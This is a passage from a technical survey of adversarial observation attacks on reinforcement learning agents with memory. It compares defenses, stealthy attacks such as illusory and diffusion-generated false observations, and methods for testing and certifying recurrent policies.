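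Nakanishi and colleagues also proposed VALT, a method that avoids training a separate adversary. It uses the agent's own value estimates to work out which false reports would hurt the agent most, and trains the agent on those reports. The version shown here, VALT-SOFT, chooses reports at random but makes more harmful ones more likely. The table gives the lowest average return across the attacks.

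| Agent | Network | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, smoothness | LSTM | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 | 2,839 |
| PPO, ATLA | LSTM | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 | 3,504 |
| SAC, plain | Feedforward | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 | −51 |
| SAC, smoothness | Feedforward | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 | 2,026 |
| SAC, VALT-SOFT | Feedforward | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 | 3,584 |

(The ATLA and VALT-SOFT agents also had a smoothness penalty on every task except Walker2d.)

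The VALT-SOFT agents, which had no memory, did better than the LSTM agents trained with ATLA on all four tasks, though only slightly on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, even a plain SAC agent trained without an adversary kept 93% of its unattacked return and did far better than either LSTM agent. An agent can therefore score well on these tests without memory, and the learning method can matter more than the network.

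This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory either, because the agents with and without it learned by different methods. Nakanishi and colleagues attribute the better scores of their PPO agents with smoothness to the LSTM, but did not train a feedforward version to check. The results also depend heavily on the particular agent and attack. The LSTM agent with ATLA and smoothness earned at least 2,408 on Ant in this test, including against PA-AD, while its 2021 counterpart had fallen to 220.

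Memory may also add little protection in these tasks. Unlike the car at the junction, a robot that slightly misjudges a joint angle may still need nearly the same action, so a policy that responds smoothly to its observations may already have most of the available protection.

### Policies that learned by imitation

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025), Kalra, Patil and colleagues attacked five types of policy that had learned to move objects with a simulated arm by copying demonstrations instead of by trial and error. One type used an LSTM. The attack adds the same faint pattern to every camera image and doesn't change the robot's readings of its own joints.

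When the attacker could use the policy's network to design the pattern, average success fell by at least 65%. A pattern designed for one type of policy often worked on another, and in the worst cases it cut success by 88% on the easiest task and 100% on the hardest. Kalra and colleagues describe three types of policy as comparatively resilient, and the LSTM policy isn't one of them. One of the three, a transformer, also uses past observations, so the results don't clearly separate policies with memory from those without it.

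Memory should help most against a fixed adversary like this one, which repeats the same pattern at every step. But these policies were trained only on clean demonstrations, which did not prepare them for it.

### Random noise

Memory has a better record against random errors. Meng, Gorbet and Kulić (2021), in *Memory-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDP*, added an LSTM to TD3, a method that normally trains memoryless policies. Their agent receives its last five observations and actions along with the current observation. They compared it with ordinary TD3 and a version that stacks recent observations, on robots similar to those above. In one test they added independent noise to every number in the observation, during and after training. The table gives the best average return each agent reached.

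| Robot | No memory | Stacked observations | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 502 | 704 | 772 |
| Ant | 1,166 | 1,520 | 1,966 |
| Walker2d | 296 | 648 | 985 |
| Hopper | 644 | 962 | 1,636 |

The LSTM agent did about as well as the memoryless one when observations were accurate, but better when the whole observation went blank one time in five. With these blanks, it scored 2,037 on Ant, compared with 654 for the memoryless agent. Blanks are easy to handle with memory because the agent can tell that a reading is missing and fall back on earlier ones.

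A smaller comparison found that memory can also reduce performance when there is little or no noise. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, Rodić (2025) used PPO to train feedforward and LSTM agents without noise, then tested them at different noise levels. On CartPole, the LSTM agent earned 229 less reward than the feedforward agent without noise and 132 more at the highest noise level. On a highway driving task, the LSTM agent also did worse at low noise and better at high noise.

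The feedforward agent earned nearly the maximum of 500 on CartPole without noise, so the LSTM agent's lower return suggests it had learned the basic task poorly. The LSTM agent had only 10 memory units and trained for 100,000 steps, and longer training might have removed the gap. Rodić also scored robustness as a fraction of each agent's noise-free return, and the LSTM agent scored highest on CartPole by that measure. This measure favours an agent with a low noise-free return, because its return has less room to fall. When the agents trained with noise, memory added little further benefit.

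### Feeding in past actions

Past actions ought to be especially useful under attack, because the adversary can't falsify them. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the agent's history includes its past actions. However, the input layer they describe for their LSTM is the size of a single observation, which suggests that the network did not receive past actions directly. The network could still recover some of this information, because the agent computes each action from the network's hidden state. Their results may therefore understate what an LSTM can do when it receives past actions as a separate input.

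Whether past actions help depends on how the network receives them. Meng and colleagues found that adding them to a stack of observations consistently made the agent worse. When observations were accurate, the agent with this stack did worse than one with no memory. They suggest that the stack became too large to learn from easily and did not separate recent information from old. With the LSTM, by contrast, removing past actions lowered the return.

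*Dynamic deep-reinforcement-learning algorithm in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Omi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tests the same LSTM agent under different kinds of error. The task is to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there for the rest of a 200-step episode. The agent observes the horizontal and vertical position of the pendulum's tip, each between −1 and 1, and the pendulum's speed of rotation.

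| Error in the observations | Effect of including past actions |
|---|---|
| Constant shift of 0.5 to 1 for three steps, ten times per episode | No clear difference |
| Slow wave with a height of 1, lasting 70 steps | Higher return |
| Waves of random height and length | Higher return |
| Independent noise at every step | Higher return, but less of it as noise increases |

Of these disturbances, the slow wave is the closest to an adversary that gradually pulls the reported position away from the true one. An agent that knows what torque it applied can predict roughly how the pendulum should have moved, and it can learn about the wave by comparing this prediction with the reports. A longer record also helped with both the slow wave and independent noise. For the brief shifts, Omi and colleagues suggest that past actions were unnecessary because a shifted observation still identifies the true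 state almost uniquely.

The tip of the pendulum moves on a circle, so its true position always satisfies x² + y² = 1. Adding a constant to both coordinates nearly always gives a point off the circle, so an agent can tell from that one report that something is wrong. An adversary in an SA-MDP would be harder to deal with because it has to report a point on the circle, which the agent can recognise as false only by using its record.

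## Using the record to detect and correct false observations

A trained LSTM may or may not learn to check new reports against its past, but a designer can build the check in. Take the car on its ten-cell road, with wheels that slip one time in ten and an adversary that can shift the reported position by at most one cell. The agent knows the car is in cell 4 and orders "forward", so the car must now be in cell 4 or 5. The agent compares these two cells with the ones that could have produced the report:

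| Report | Cells that could produce it | Cells left after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5 |
| 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 5 |

A report of "cell 6" would mean the car had jumped two cells after one command, which is impossible, so the agent rejects the report. The agent also learns that the car is in cell 5.

The check uses only the perturbation set and a list of possible moves. It assigns no probabilities to the reports, so an adversary that stays within B(s) can never make the agent rule out the true cell. A belief based on assumed error rates does not have this guarantee.

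But the adversary can choose less informative lies. If it reports "cell 5" after this command and again after the next one, the agent can't exclude cell 4, 5 or 6, wherever the car actually is.

### Planning for the worst remaining state

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, built a learning method around this check. Their agent keeps a set M of states that the environment could be in. After each action it lists every state reachable from M, then keeps those that could have produced the new report. (They call M a belief, although it contains no probabilities.) The agent then picks the action a with the highest value of

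min over m in M of Q(m, a)

where Q(m, a) is its learned estimate of the return from taking action a in state m. The agent follows this rule in training as well as in use, so it learns the value of behaving this cautiously.

Exact sets are impractical when a state consists of many continuous numbers. Sun and Zheng replace them with a recurrent network that keeps weighted guesses, called particles, and turns each one into a predicted state. Together, the predictions serve as M. The network learns from runs in which the agent and the adversary both act at random. This method loses the guarantee, because all the predictions can miss the true state and a deliberate adversary may mislead the network in ways it did not encounter in training.

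They tested the agent in a gridworld with continuous positions, where it has to find gold and avoid a bomb. It averaged 163 without an attack. Under PA-AD, it averaged 172 with a small limit on the false reports and 177 with a large one, while an ordinary DQN agent averaged no more than 36. A simpler attack, which tries to make the agent's preferred action unlikely at each step, cut the agent's averages to 147 and 114. Each average covers only ten runs, and the standard deviation at the larger limit was also 114, so the difference between the two attacks could be chance.

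Sun and Zheng also tested the two parts of the design separately. Under a third attack, the full agent averaged 176, while worst-case planning alone and state prediction alone each averaged at most 71. Without predictions, the planner had to guard against every state near the latest report, so the gap of at least 105 gives a rough estimate of how much the record helps. The gap may overstate the benefit, because that planner was trained with predictions but tested without them.

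Planning for the worst state can be too cautious because M leaves out the slip probabilities, which the adversary can't change. Suppose the car starts in cell 4, drives forward twice, and receives "cell 5" both times. Turning would be a mistake in two of the three cells in M, so the pessimistic agent drives on and usually misses the junction. But the wheels slip only one time in ten, so the car is in cell 6 with probability 0.81. An agent that ignores the reports and always drives forward twice, then turns, gets an expected reward of 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62 against any adversary.

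The check also depends on the right limit for the adversary. Suppose the adversary can really shift reports by two cells, and the wheels slip on the first command:

1. The car stays in cell 4 and the adversary reports 6. The agent concludes that the car is in cell 5.
2. The next command takes the car to cell 5 and the adversary reports 7. The agent concludes that the car is in cell 6, and turns into the wall.

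Both reports pass the check. Sun and Zheng leave open how an attacker might manipulate the agent's set of possible states. In this case, the attacker can do so if its limit is wider than the agent expects.

### Considering what the adversary would have done

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* describes a less pessimistic design. Adversarial counterfactual error is the difference between the agent's expected return if the observation were true and nobody were attacking, and its expected return under attack, given its belief about the true state. Training rewards a high ordinary return and penalises a step-by-step estimate of this error.

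The agent forms its belief by considering the adversary's options. For each state near the reported one, it compares how much this report would change its action there with how much the most disruptive available report would. A state gets less weight if the adversary could have sent a much more disruptive report from it.

Suppose the car's policy is to turn at cell 6 and drive on everywhere else, and the report is "cell 6". If the car is actually in cell 5 or 7, this is the most disruptive report the adversary could send, but if the car is in cell 6, the report is true and changes nothing. The published formula gives cells 5 and 7 a probability of 42% each and cell 6 only 16%, so the agent suspects the report even when nobody is attacking. The formula still gives cell 7 a probability of 42% when the car has just left cell 4, because this version of the method uses only the current report.

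The agent is therefore memoryless. Under PA-AD, it had the highest scores among the methods that didn't adapt between episodes: 2,580 on Hopper, 4,931 on Walker2d, 3,205 on Ant and 4,478 on HalfCheetah. Those methods included an unadapted version of Protected, which uses an LSTM.

The researchers also added an LSTM to their own method and tested it on two simulated driving tasks. Under the maximal action difference attack, the version with the LSTM scored 25.21 on the first task, compared with 24.21 for the memoryless agent, and both scored 14.88 on the second. However, the paper's main results list the memoryless agent's score on the first task as 23.21, a discrepancy as large as the gain.

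Protected seems to depend more on its history. When the researchers limited its input to a single observation, it scored 2,198 on Hopper, 3,410 on Walker2d and 2,241 on HalfCheetah under the same attack. The LSTM version scored 2,398, 3,887 and 4,551, even without adapting between episodes. But the single-observation version also scored much lower without an attack, so part of the drop came from weaker general skill. On Hopper and Walker2d, it kept a larger share of its unattacked score than the LSTM version did.

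### Detection followed by denoising

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) leaves the agent's policy unchanged and puts two recurrent autoencoders in front of it. Autoencoders are networks trained to compress their input and then reconstruct it.

1. The detector has seen only sequences of normal observations, so it should reconstruct normal observations well and false ones badly. If any number in the reconstruction differs from the report by more than a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.
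2. After an alarm, the denoiser estimates the true observation from the sequence, and the policy acts on that estimate. Without an alarm, the policy acts on the report itself.

An agent defended this way performs normally when nobody attacks, except when the defense raises a false alarm. Xiong and colleagues tested it on simulated robots under four types of attack and found that it performed comparably to agents trained under attack.

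Training the denoiser requires examples of false observations. To avoid damaging a real robot, Xiong and colleagues record normal runs and then apply the attacks to the recordings, so the robot never acts on a false observation in the training data. A real attack can make the robot stumble in ways that neither the detector nor the denoiser was trained on, and the detector may then flag true observations as false.

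The two networks also receive observations but not the agent's actions, which makes a slow attack harder to notice. If the reported position drifts by 0.01 per step and the reconstruction follows it, the difference between the two may never reach the threshold, even though the reported position is off by 1 after 100 steps. Targeted GPS spoofing works in much the same way.

Newer denoisers use diffusion models, networks trained to turn noisy data back into realistic data in small steps. One of them, DMBP, reconstructs the true state from the recent record. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that a straightforward use of DMBP relies on true initial states and performs poorly when the observations carry an unknown offset. The proposed correction first uses a forecasting model to estimate the offset and subtracts it.

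### Reports that fit the past

Kaplowitz and colleagues argue that an agent with memory can gain by detecting patterns in its observations. An adversary that expects this can avoid leaving such patterns. In *Illusory Attacks* (2022), Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues studied adversaries that keep their reports statistically close to what the agent would observe without an attack. They call an attack perfect when the two are statistically identical, in which case no test of the agent's record can reveal it.

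Their smallest example has one decision and two possible states, each with its own right action. The first state occurs with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The published returns are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right action in the first state, 1/2 for the right action in the second, and 0 for a wrong action. With these rewards, an agent that trusts honest reports earns 1 on average.

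An adversary that always lies reduces this to 0. But it also reports the first state two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. No single report looks wrong, so the agent has to remember earlier episodes to notice the change. Over 30 episodes, the agent would expect about 10 reports of the first state but get about 20, nearly four standard deviations too many.

A perfect attack has to keep the observations at their expected frequencies, so the adversary still lies whenever the first state occurs but lies only half the time in the second. The agent now takes the right action in one case out of three and earns 1/6. It does so without detecting anything, because the adversary has to lie less often.

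If the agent ignores the reports and always takes the action that suits the first state, it earns 2/3 against any adversary. An agent that trusts the reports earns only a quarter of that, even when the adversary is forced to be consistent.

### What consistency costs the adversary

Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained adversaries to attack agents on four simulated control tasks. They penalised an adversary when its new report was far from what the environment's dynamics would produce, given the last report and the agent's action. A detector trained on normal runs then scored how unusual each step looked and added up the scores. It raised a false alarm in about 3% of episodes without an attack.

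| Task | No attack | Unrestricted attack | Consistent attack | Share of damage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 11 | over 99% |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | −980 | 66% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | −241 | 67% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | −261 | 71% |

The detector caught the unrestricted attacks in at least 95% of episodes and the consistent ones in less than 4%, which is about the rate of false alarms. The consistent attacks did roughly a third less damage on three tasks and almost as much on CartPole. Having a record therefore reduces the damage on those three tasks even when the agent raises no alarm.

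The adversary has a reason to choose a weaker attack that avoids detection only if being detected would hinder it. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that it would, and count a detected attack as a complete failure. But if the agent has no safe fallback, such as stopping or handing control to a person, the adversary can ignore the detector and use the stronger attack.

They also tested perfect attacks on these tasks. The adversary replaces the true starting state with its mirror image, then simulates how that imaginary run would continue under the agent's actions, so the agent receives a completely plausible record. This adversary could change reports by much more than the one in the table, but the agent still earned 679 on Hopper and 6 on HalfCheetah. In a perfect attack, the adversary can't choose a new false report at each step, because after the first report the imaginary run follows the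 normal dynamics.

People couldn't spot the consistent attacks either. Ten participants watched short videos of Pendulum and CartPole and marked those that looked different from a normal run. They marked 34% of the normal videos, 32% of those with a consistent attack and more than 80% of those with an unrestricted one. Ten participants are too few to rule out a small difference between the first two figures.

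Other attacks are much less restricted. The attack in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) needs only recordings of somebody performing the task safely, and no access to the agent's network. It limits how much each number in an observation can change at each step, but doesn't require successive observations to be consistent with each other, so a check against the record might still catch it.

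### Forged histories in images

Franzmeyer and colleagues attacked agents whose observations were short lists of numbers. Consistent false observations are harder to produce as images, because the adversary has to generate a convincing scene. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does this. It uses a diffusion model to generate realistic false images and steers the model toward those that make the agent choose badly. Sun and Zheng helped develop the attack and used it against their own earlier defence.

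The attack, called SHIFT, has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and changes something important, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crosswalk. The false image stays close to the real scene, but a pedestrian who suddenly vanishes doesn't fit the earlier images. SHIFT-I continues the history the agent has observed, including the false images. It can show a car that has already passed the crosswalk when the real one hasn't reached it.

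The table gives average scores when the adversary attacks at every step. DP-DQN combines Sun and Zheng's worst-case planning with a diffusion model. The AirSim task is simulated driving.

| Agent | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

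Without an attack, the ordinary agent scores 34.1 on Freeway and 40.3 on AirSim. Both defences help considerably against SHIFT-O, but against SHIFT-I on AirSim they do no better than no defence. A denoiser that reconstructs the present from the recent record can't help much when the adversary has forged that record, because the false image then fits it.

In Freeway, both defended agents scored lower under SHIFT-I than an agent would by always moving forward without looking at the screen. Sun and Zheng noted in 2024 that this strategy earns about 21 points, and no false image can lower that score.

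These attacks exceed the limits that the defences assumed. Earlier attacks on DP-DQN could change each pixel only slightly and left it with 28 to 31 points on Freeway. SHIFT can show any image that looks realistic, so its perturbation set is far larger. The comparison mostly shows how much a defence depends on its assumptions about B(s), as did the example of the car whose position the adversary could shift by two cells.

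SHIFT-I has to keep its false images consistent over time. When Sun and colleagues let it steer the agent at only a quarter of the steps, it still had to generate false images at the others, or the agent would have detected the inconsistency. SHIFT-O can show the agent true images between attacks. At the same rate, SHIFT-O did much less damage on Freeway, where the agent with DMBP still earned a reward of 31.0.

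Sun and colleagues describe a trilemma for attackers. An attack can change the meaning of an image, fit the agent's history or stay close to the truth, but existing attacks achieve at most two of these. The SHIFT-I attack does not stay close to the truth, so an agent can detect it with even one true observation before the harm is done. A second camera that the adversary can't reach may therefore help more than a longer record from the first camera.

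### When the model behind the record is wrong

A record of actions is useful only if the agent knows what those actions do. Relying on such knowledge is a well-known risk in control theory. The standard estimator, the Kalman filter, predicts the system's state from its last estimate and the last command, then corrects the prediction using the new measurement. For a linear system with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, the optimal controller acts on this estimate as if it were the true state.

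*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) revisits an example by the control theorist John Doyle in which a system run by this optimal controller becomes unstable if it responds to commands just 0.07% more strongly than the model predicts, or about 2% more weakly. Controllers that measure the full state directly have guaranteed safety margins, but those that rely on an estimator do not.

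Reinforcement learning can produce the same weakness. Venkataraman and Seiler tried 100,000 random policies with a small internal memory on Doyle's system and kept the one with the lowest cost, which was within 8% of the optimum. With that policy, the system became unstable if its response was just 0.6% stronger than expected.

This is fragility to errors in the model or the control loop, not to falsified observations. A designer who adds an estimator to guard against false reports still has to test for this fragility, because a worn motor or a heavier load can change how the system responds even without an adversary.

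Venkataraman and Seiler improved the margins by randomly varying the strength of the system's response to commands during training. Larger variations made the policies more robust but somewhat reduced their performance. In Doyle's example, adding more random disturbance to the state made the margins smaller.

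## Testing and certifying an agent with memory

A recurrent agent may keep its return under attack because of its memory, because the adversary is weak, or because it was trained better than the memoryless agent it is compared with. In the test below, the tester trains an adversary with access to the agent's hidden state, compares agents that differ only in memory, corrupts a single observation and tracks the effects, and reruns the episode to find out what carried those effects forward. The test works best with a simulator whose state the tester can save and restore.

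### Step 1: give the adversary the hidden state

The worst adversary against a fixed memoryless policy needs to know only the current true state. Lemma 1 in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues proves this by treating the adversary's problem as an MDP whose actions are the reports it sends the agent. Reports outside B(s), the set allowed in state s, carry a penalty so large that an optimal adversary never sends one.

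Against a recurrent policy, the true state is not enough, because the same report in the same true state can lead to different actions. The adversary also has to track the hidden state h, just as it tracks the memory node of a finite-state controller. With the pair (s, h) as its state, it again faces an MDP, so it needs to know nothing else. (If the network also takes the previous action as an input, the adversary needs that too.)

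Testing against a memoryless adversary, which knows only the true state, overstates the value of memory. In the two-stage game, the agent that waited for proof earned 0.25 against this adversary and −0.5 against one that knew the agent's first move. A tester who used only the memoryless adversary would have ranked this agent above one that always bets and earns 0.

The tester can feed the agent's hidden state directly to the adversary or, as Zhang and colleagues did for their LSTM agents in 2021, give the adversary its own recurrent network. Direct access leaves the adversary less to learn, but the larger input can make training harder. An LSTM with 64 units has a hidden state of 128 numbers, while an observation of the Hopper robot has 11. It is worth trying both methods and keeping the result with the lower return for the agent.

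When an agent has memory, an attack that searches for a harmful observation at each step needs both the true past observations and the corrupted ones the agent received. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, attacked agents that act on several recent frames. Their attack uses the true past frames to judge how bad an action would be, and the corrupted ones to predict which action the agent will take. If it used the true frames for both, it would predict the actions of an agent whose memory had not been corrupted.

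If the return is clearly lower when the adversary knows the hidden state, the earlier figure overstated how well the agent with memory performs under attack. If the return is higher, the adversary's training has failed, because an adversary can always ignore extra information. The tester can check the training method on a small problem with a known answer, such as the two-stage game, where the trained adversary should reduce the waiting agent's return to −0.5.

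The environment also has to be unpredictable, or an agent could pass the test with a fixed sequence of actions, as it can in Freeway from the default start. Kumar and colleagues prevented this by using versions of the Atari games that randomly repeat some of the agent's actions.

### Step 2: change only the memory

The recurrent and feedforward agents that Zhang and colleagues compared in 2021 differed in network size, tuning and smoothness penalty as well as memory. For the feedforward agents, Zhang and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much any permitted report could change the action, and penalised that limit. Calculating this limit takes a lot of computation for LSTMs, so for the recurrent agents they used a two-step search for a harmful report and penalised the change it caused. A search can miss the worst report, so the two penalties may not give the same protection.

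A better control is the same recurrent network with its hidden state reset to zero before every step, in both training and testing. It can share the learning algorithm, training time, penalty and number of tuning trials with the agent that keeps its memory. The reset means the recurrent weights have no effect, so a second control with a wider layer is useful to make up for the lost capacity. The tester should train several agents of each kind, because two agents with identical settings can differ by more than the effect under study. If the agent with memory has no advantage over these controls, any advantage it showed over a weaker control came from something other than memory.

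Kumar and colleagues' results on CartPole show how hard an unmatched comparison is to interpret. One agent used only the latest observation and another used the last five. A single observation already describes the whole state in this task, so the extra frames were unnecessary. Without a defence, the five-frame agent was much more vulnerable. Kumar and colleagues suggest that its larger input, 20 numbers instead of 4, made the network easier to fool. But each corrupted frame also stays in the input for five decisions, so one change can affect all five. The agents also had different learning rates. The experiment can't separate these causes, but the next two steps of the test can help.

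### Step 3: corrupt one observation

To measure the effect of one false report, a tester can run an episode without an attack, saving the simulator's state at every step, and then repeat it with one false report and accurate observations from then on. Both runs should use the same random numbers, so that every difference comes from the false report. The tester then records how many later actions change and how much return the agent loses. Tests of a random policy should compare action probabilities instead of sampled actions, and tests with continuous actions should measure the distance between the actions in the two runs.

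To find the most damaging report, train the adversary from step 1 with permission to lie only once. The differences in later actions then tend to follow one of three patterns:

| Difference in later actions | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Fades after some steps | Fading memory, or an environment in which the agent can recover |
| Stays at about the same level | A latch, a running sum, or a lasting change in the environment |
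| Grows | Unstable memory, or chaotic motion |

A tester who looks only at the average loss can miss a latch. If one false report in 200 flips a latch and makes the agent lose its whole return of 100, while the other 199 cause no loss, the average loss is only 0.5. The tester should therefore report the largest loss as well.

Tests should also include short runs of false reports. A single reading of about 2.0 flips the latch h′ = tanh(2h + x) from "closed" to "open", but so do three readings of 1.0 in a row. If the adversary's limit is 1.0 per reading, a test with only one false report will miss this weakness.

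### Step 4: find what carried the error

To separate the effects of corrupted memory from those of a changed environment, a tester can first restore the environment to its state in the clean run but leave the agent with its corrupted hidden state. The agent then receives true observations, so anything it does differently from the clean run comes from its memory. In a second test, the tester leaves the environment as the attack left it and gives the agent the hidden state it would have computed from true observations, so any remaining loss comes from the environment.

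Suppose the drone that has to hover over a mark remembers a running average of its reported distance from the mark. At each step, the new average is half the old average plus half the latest report, and the drone moves back by 10% of the new average. While the drone is exactly over the mark, the adversary reports once that it is 1 m away. The average rises to 50 cm, so the drone moves 5 cm off the mark. The last column gives the sum of the drone's distances from the mark over all later steps.

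| Rerun | Position at start | Memory at start | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors remain | 5 cm off | 50 cm | 100 cm |
| Only the memory is wrong | On the mark | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| Only the position is wrong | 5 cm off | 0 cm | 50 cm |

Half of the total comes from the memory, but removing the memory would not reduce the total, because the memoryless drone's distances also add up to 100 cm. That drone moves 10 cm off the mark at once, while memory lowers the peak to 8 cm and spreads the error over more steps. Step 4 therefore locates an error, but only the comparison in step 2 can show whether the agent would do better without memory.

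The two parts add up exactly because the drone's equations are linear, but they may not in other tasks. If each partial rerun loses little but the full run loses a lot, the two errors reinforce each other. Faster forgetting or an occasional reset may help if the loss comes mainly from the memory, but if it comes mainly from the environment, the designer has to prevent the first wrong action.

A tester can't restore a physical robot's environment, but can start the network from a corrupted hidden state, feed it a recorded episode, and count how many of its actions differ from the recorded ones. For the drone, the error in the average halves at every step of this replay, so it falls below 1% of its initial size after seven steps.

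### What Theorem 5 guarantees

A test gives only an upper limit on the guaranteed value, while a certificate gives a lower limit. Theorem 5 in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues provides one for memoryless policies. If V(s) is the policy's value without an adversary and Ṽ(s) is its value against the worst one, then in every state

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α · D, with α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · Rₘₐₓ

Here Rₘₐₓ is the largest absolute value of the reward. D measures how much a permitted false report can change the policy's action distribution. It is the largest total variation distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ), over all states s and all reports ŝ in B(s). The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of actions.

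A policy that chooses its action by coin toss at every step has D = 0, so an adversary can't lower its return. It can still be a bad policy, because the theorem compares each policy only with its own unattacked return. For other policies the bound is often very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, while no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore useful only when D is below about 0.5%. For a deterministic policy, D is either 0 or 1, so the theorem either guarantees no loss or gives no useful bound.

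The theorem doesn't cover a policy whose hidden state is already corrupted. Its proof compares the original policy with a second memoryless policy, which in each true state s takes the action the original would take given the adversary's report for s. A recurrent agent under attack does not behave like this second policy, because its action in s also depends on earlier false reports.

A test that varies only the current report can miss attacks on an agent with memory. For example, a car that acts one step late turns if its previous report was "cell 5", because it should now be in cell 6. Changing the current report never changes the current action, so a tester who varied only that report would find D = 0 and wrongly conclude that no attack could do harm. If an adversary reports "cell 5" while the car is in cell 4, the car drives forward to cell 5 and then turns into the wall.

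The comparison has to include the past. Let dₜ be the largest distance, at step t, between the agent's action distribution after true reports and its distribution after any false reports that the adversary could have sent, with the same true states and actions so far. Now imagine a clean run and an attacked run that share their random numbers as far as possible. The environment stays in the same state in both until the actions differ, and the chance that they have differed by step t is at most d₀ + … + dₜ. With rewards between 0 and 1, this gives

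loss ≤ Σₜ γᵗ · min(1, d₀ + … + dₜ)

If dₜ stays at 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the agent loses at most 10 out of a possible 100. If dₜ starts at 0.001 and grows by 0.001 at every step, as it might when errors build up in memory, the limit rises to about 75.

### Bounding the hidden state

To calculate dₜ, one has to know which hidden states the adversary can produce. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the set of reachable hidden states as a recursion. It starts with the initial hidden state, H₀ = {h₀}, and continues with

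Hₜ = {f(h, x) : h in Hₜ₋₁, x in Xₜ}

where f is the network's update of its hidden state and Xₜ contains the inputs the adversary may supply at step t. For a fading memory of one number, the width of this set settles, as the decay formula implies. With more numbers, the exact set soon becomes too complicated to store, so programs replace it with a simpler, larger set. The simplest choice is a separate interval for each number.

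Intervals can grow without limit even when the memory fades. Suppose the hidden state is a pair of numbers. At each step the network rotates the pair by 45 degrees, shrinks it by 10% and adds two inputs, each of which the adversary can shift by 0.1.

| Steps | Largest possible error in either number | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 3.7 |
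| 20 | 1.05 | 45 |
| No limit | 1.20 | Infinite |

The intervals describe a square, including the corners, where both errors are largest. After a few steps, no sequence of inputs can produce those corners. Rotating the square and drawing a new upright square around it makes it about 41% wider, which more than cancels the 10% shrinkage. Marzari and Marchesini point out that impossible hidden states like those corners can make a verification program report failures that could never occur.

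A bound on the distance between hidden states works better here. Each step shrinks the existing error by 10%, and the inputs add at most 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.14, so the total error cannot exceed 0.14/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 1.4, however long the episode lasts. Yoshihara and colleagues' limit on an LSTM's recovery time is a related certificate. A latch pushes some hidden states apart, so it has no bound that relies on every step shrinking every error.

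There are three main ways to certify a trained agent with memory:

| Method | Policies with memory | Adversaries with memory | Where it becomes too loose or costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation through the network | Yes | Yes, within a limit at each step | A few steps for LSTMs, tens of steps for simpler networks |
| Reachability of the closed loop | Yes, if the network is small | Yes, within a limit at each step | Depends on the task, but bounds usually loosen and costs rise with every step |
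| Smoothing | Yes, of any size | Yes, within a limit for the whole episode | No fixed horizon, but weak if the adversary's total budget grows with the episode |

### Bound propagation through the network

Bound propagation keeps track of how the numbers in a network depend on each other. It encloses each curved function between two straight lines, then combines the lines to bound the output in terms of the inputs. For the two-number memory above, which has no curved functions, this would give the exact figures. In a real network, every curved function adds some error, and the recurrent connections carry that error into later steps.

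LSTMs are especially difficult to certify because they multiply the outputs of their gates by other numbers. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that encloses these products between flat planes. In its example of a single LSTM cell with one input between −1.2 and 1.2, the planes are much tighter than intervals, but even the best ones cannot certify the cell without further refinement.

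Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into cases. If a unit's input could be positive or negative, they treat the two possibilities separately, so the straight lines fit each one better. The proof must hold in every case. The number of cases can double with each split, so they split only the few units that seem to matter most, starting with the earliest steps.

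Lin and Hong tested splitting on networks that classify sequences, with 50 sequences per setting. They raised the limit on the adversary until the basic method failed, then checked whether splitting could still complete the proof at that limit. For a simple recurrent network with 64 units, splitting completed 32 of 50 proofs on sequences of 8 steps, but only 12 of 50 on sequences of 32 steps. For an LSTM with 16 units, it completed 32 of 43 proofs at 2 steps and 8 of 50 at 7 steps. A failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists. Lin and Hong attribute the decline to errors that build up over the sequence, with four more gates to approximate at every step of an LSTM. Their longest sequences had 45 steps for simple networks and 7 for LSTMs, far fewer than in most control tasks.

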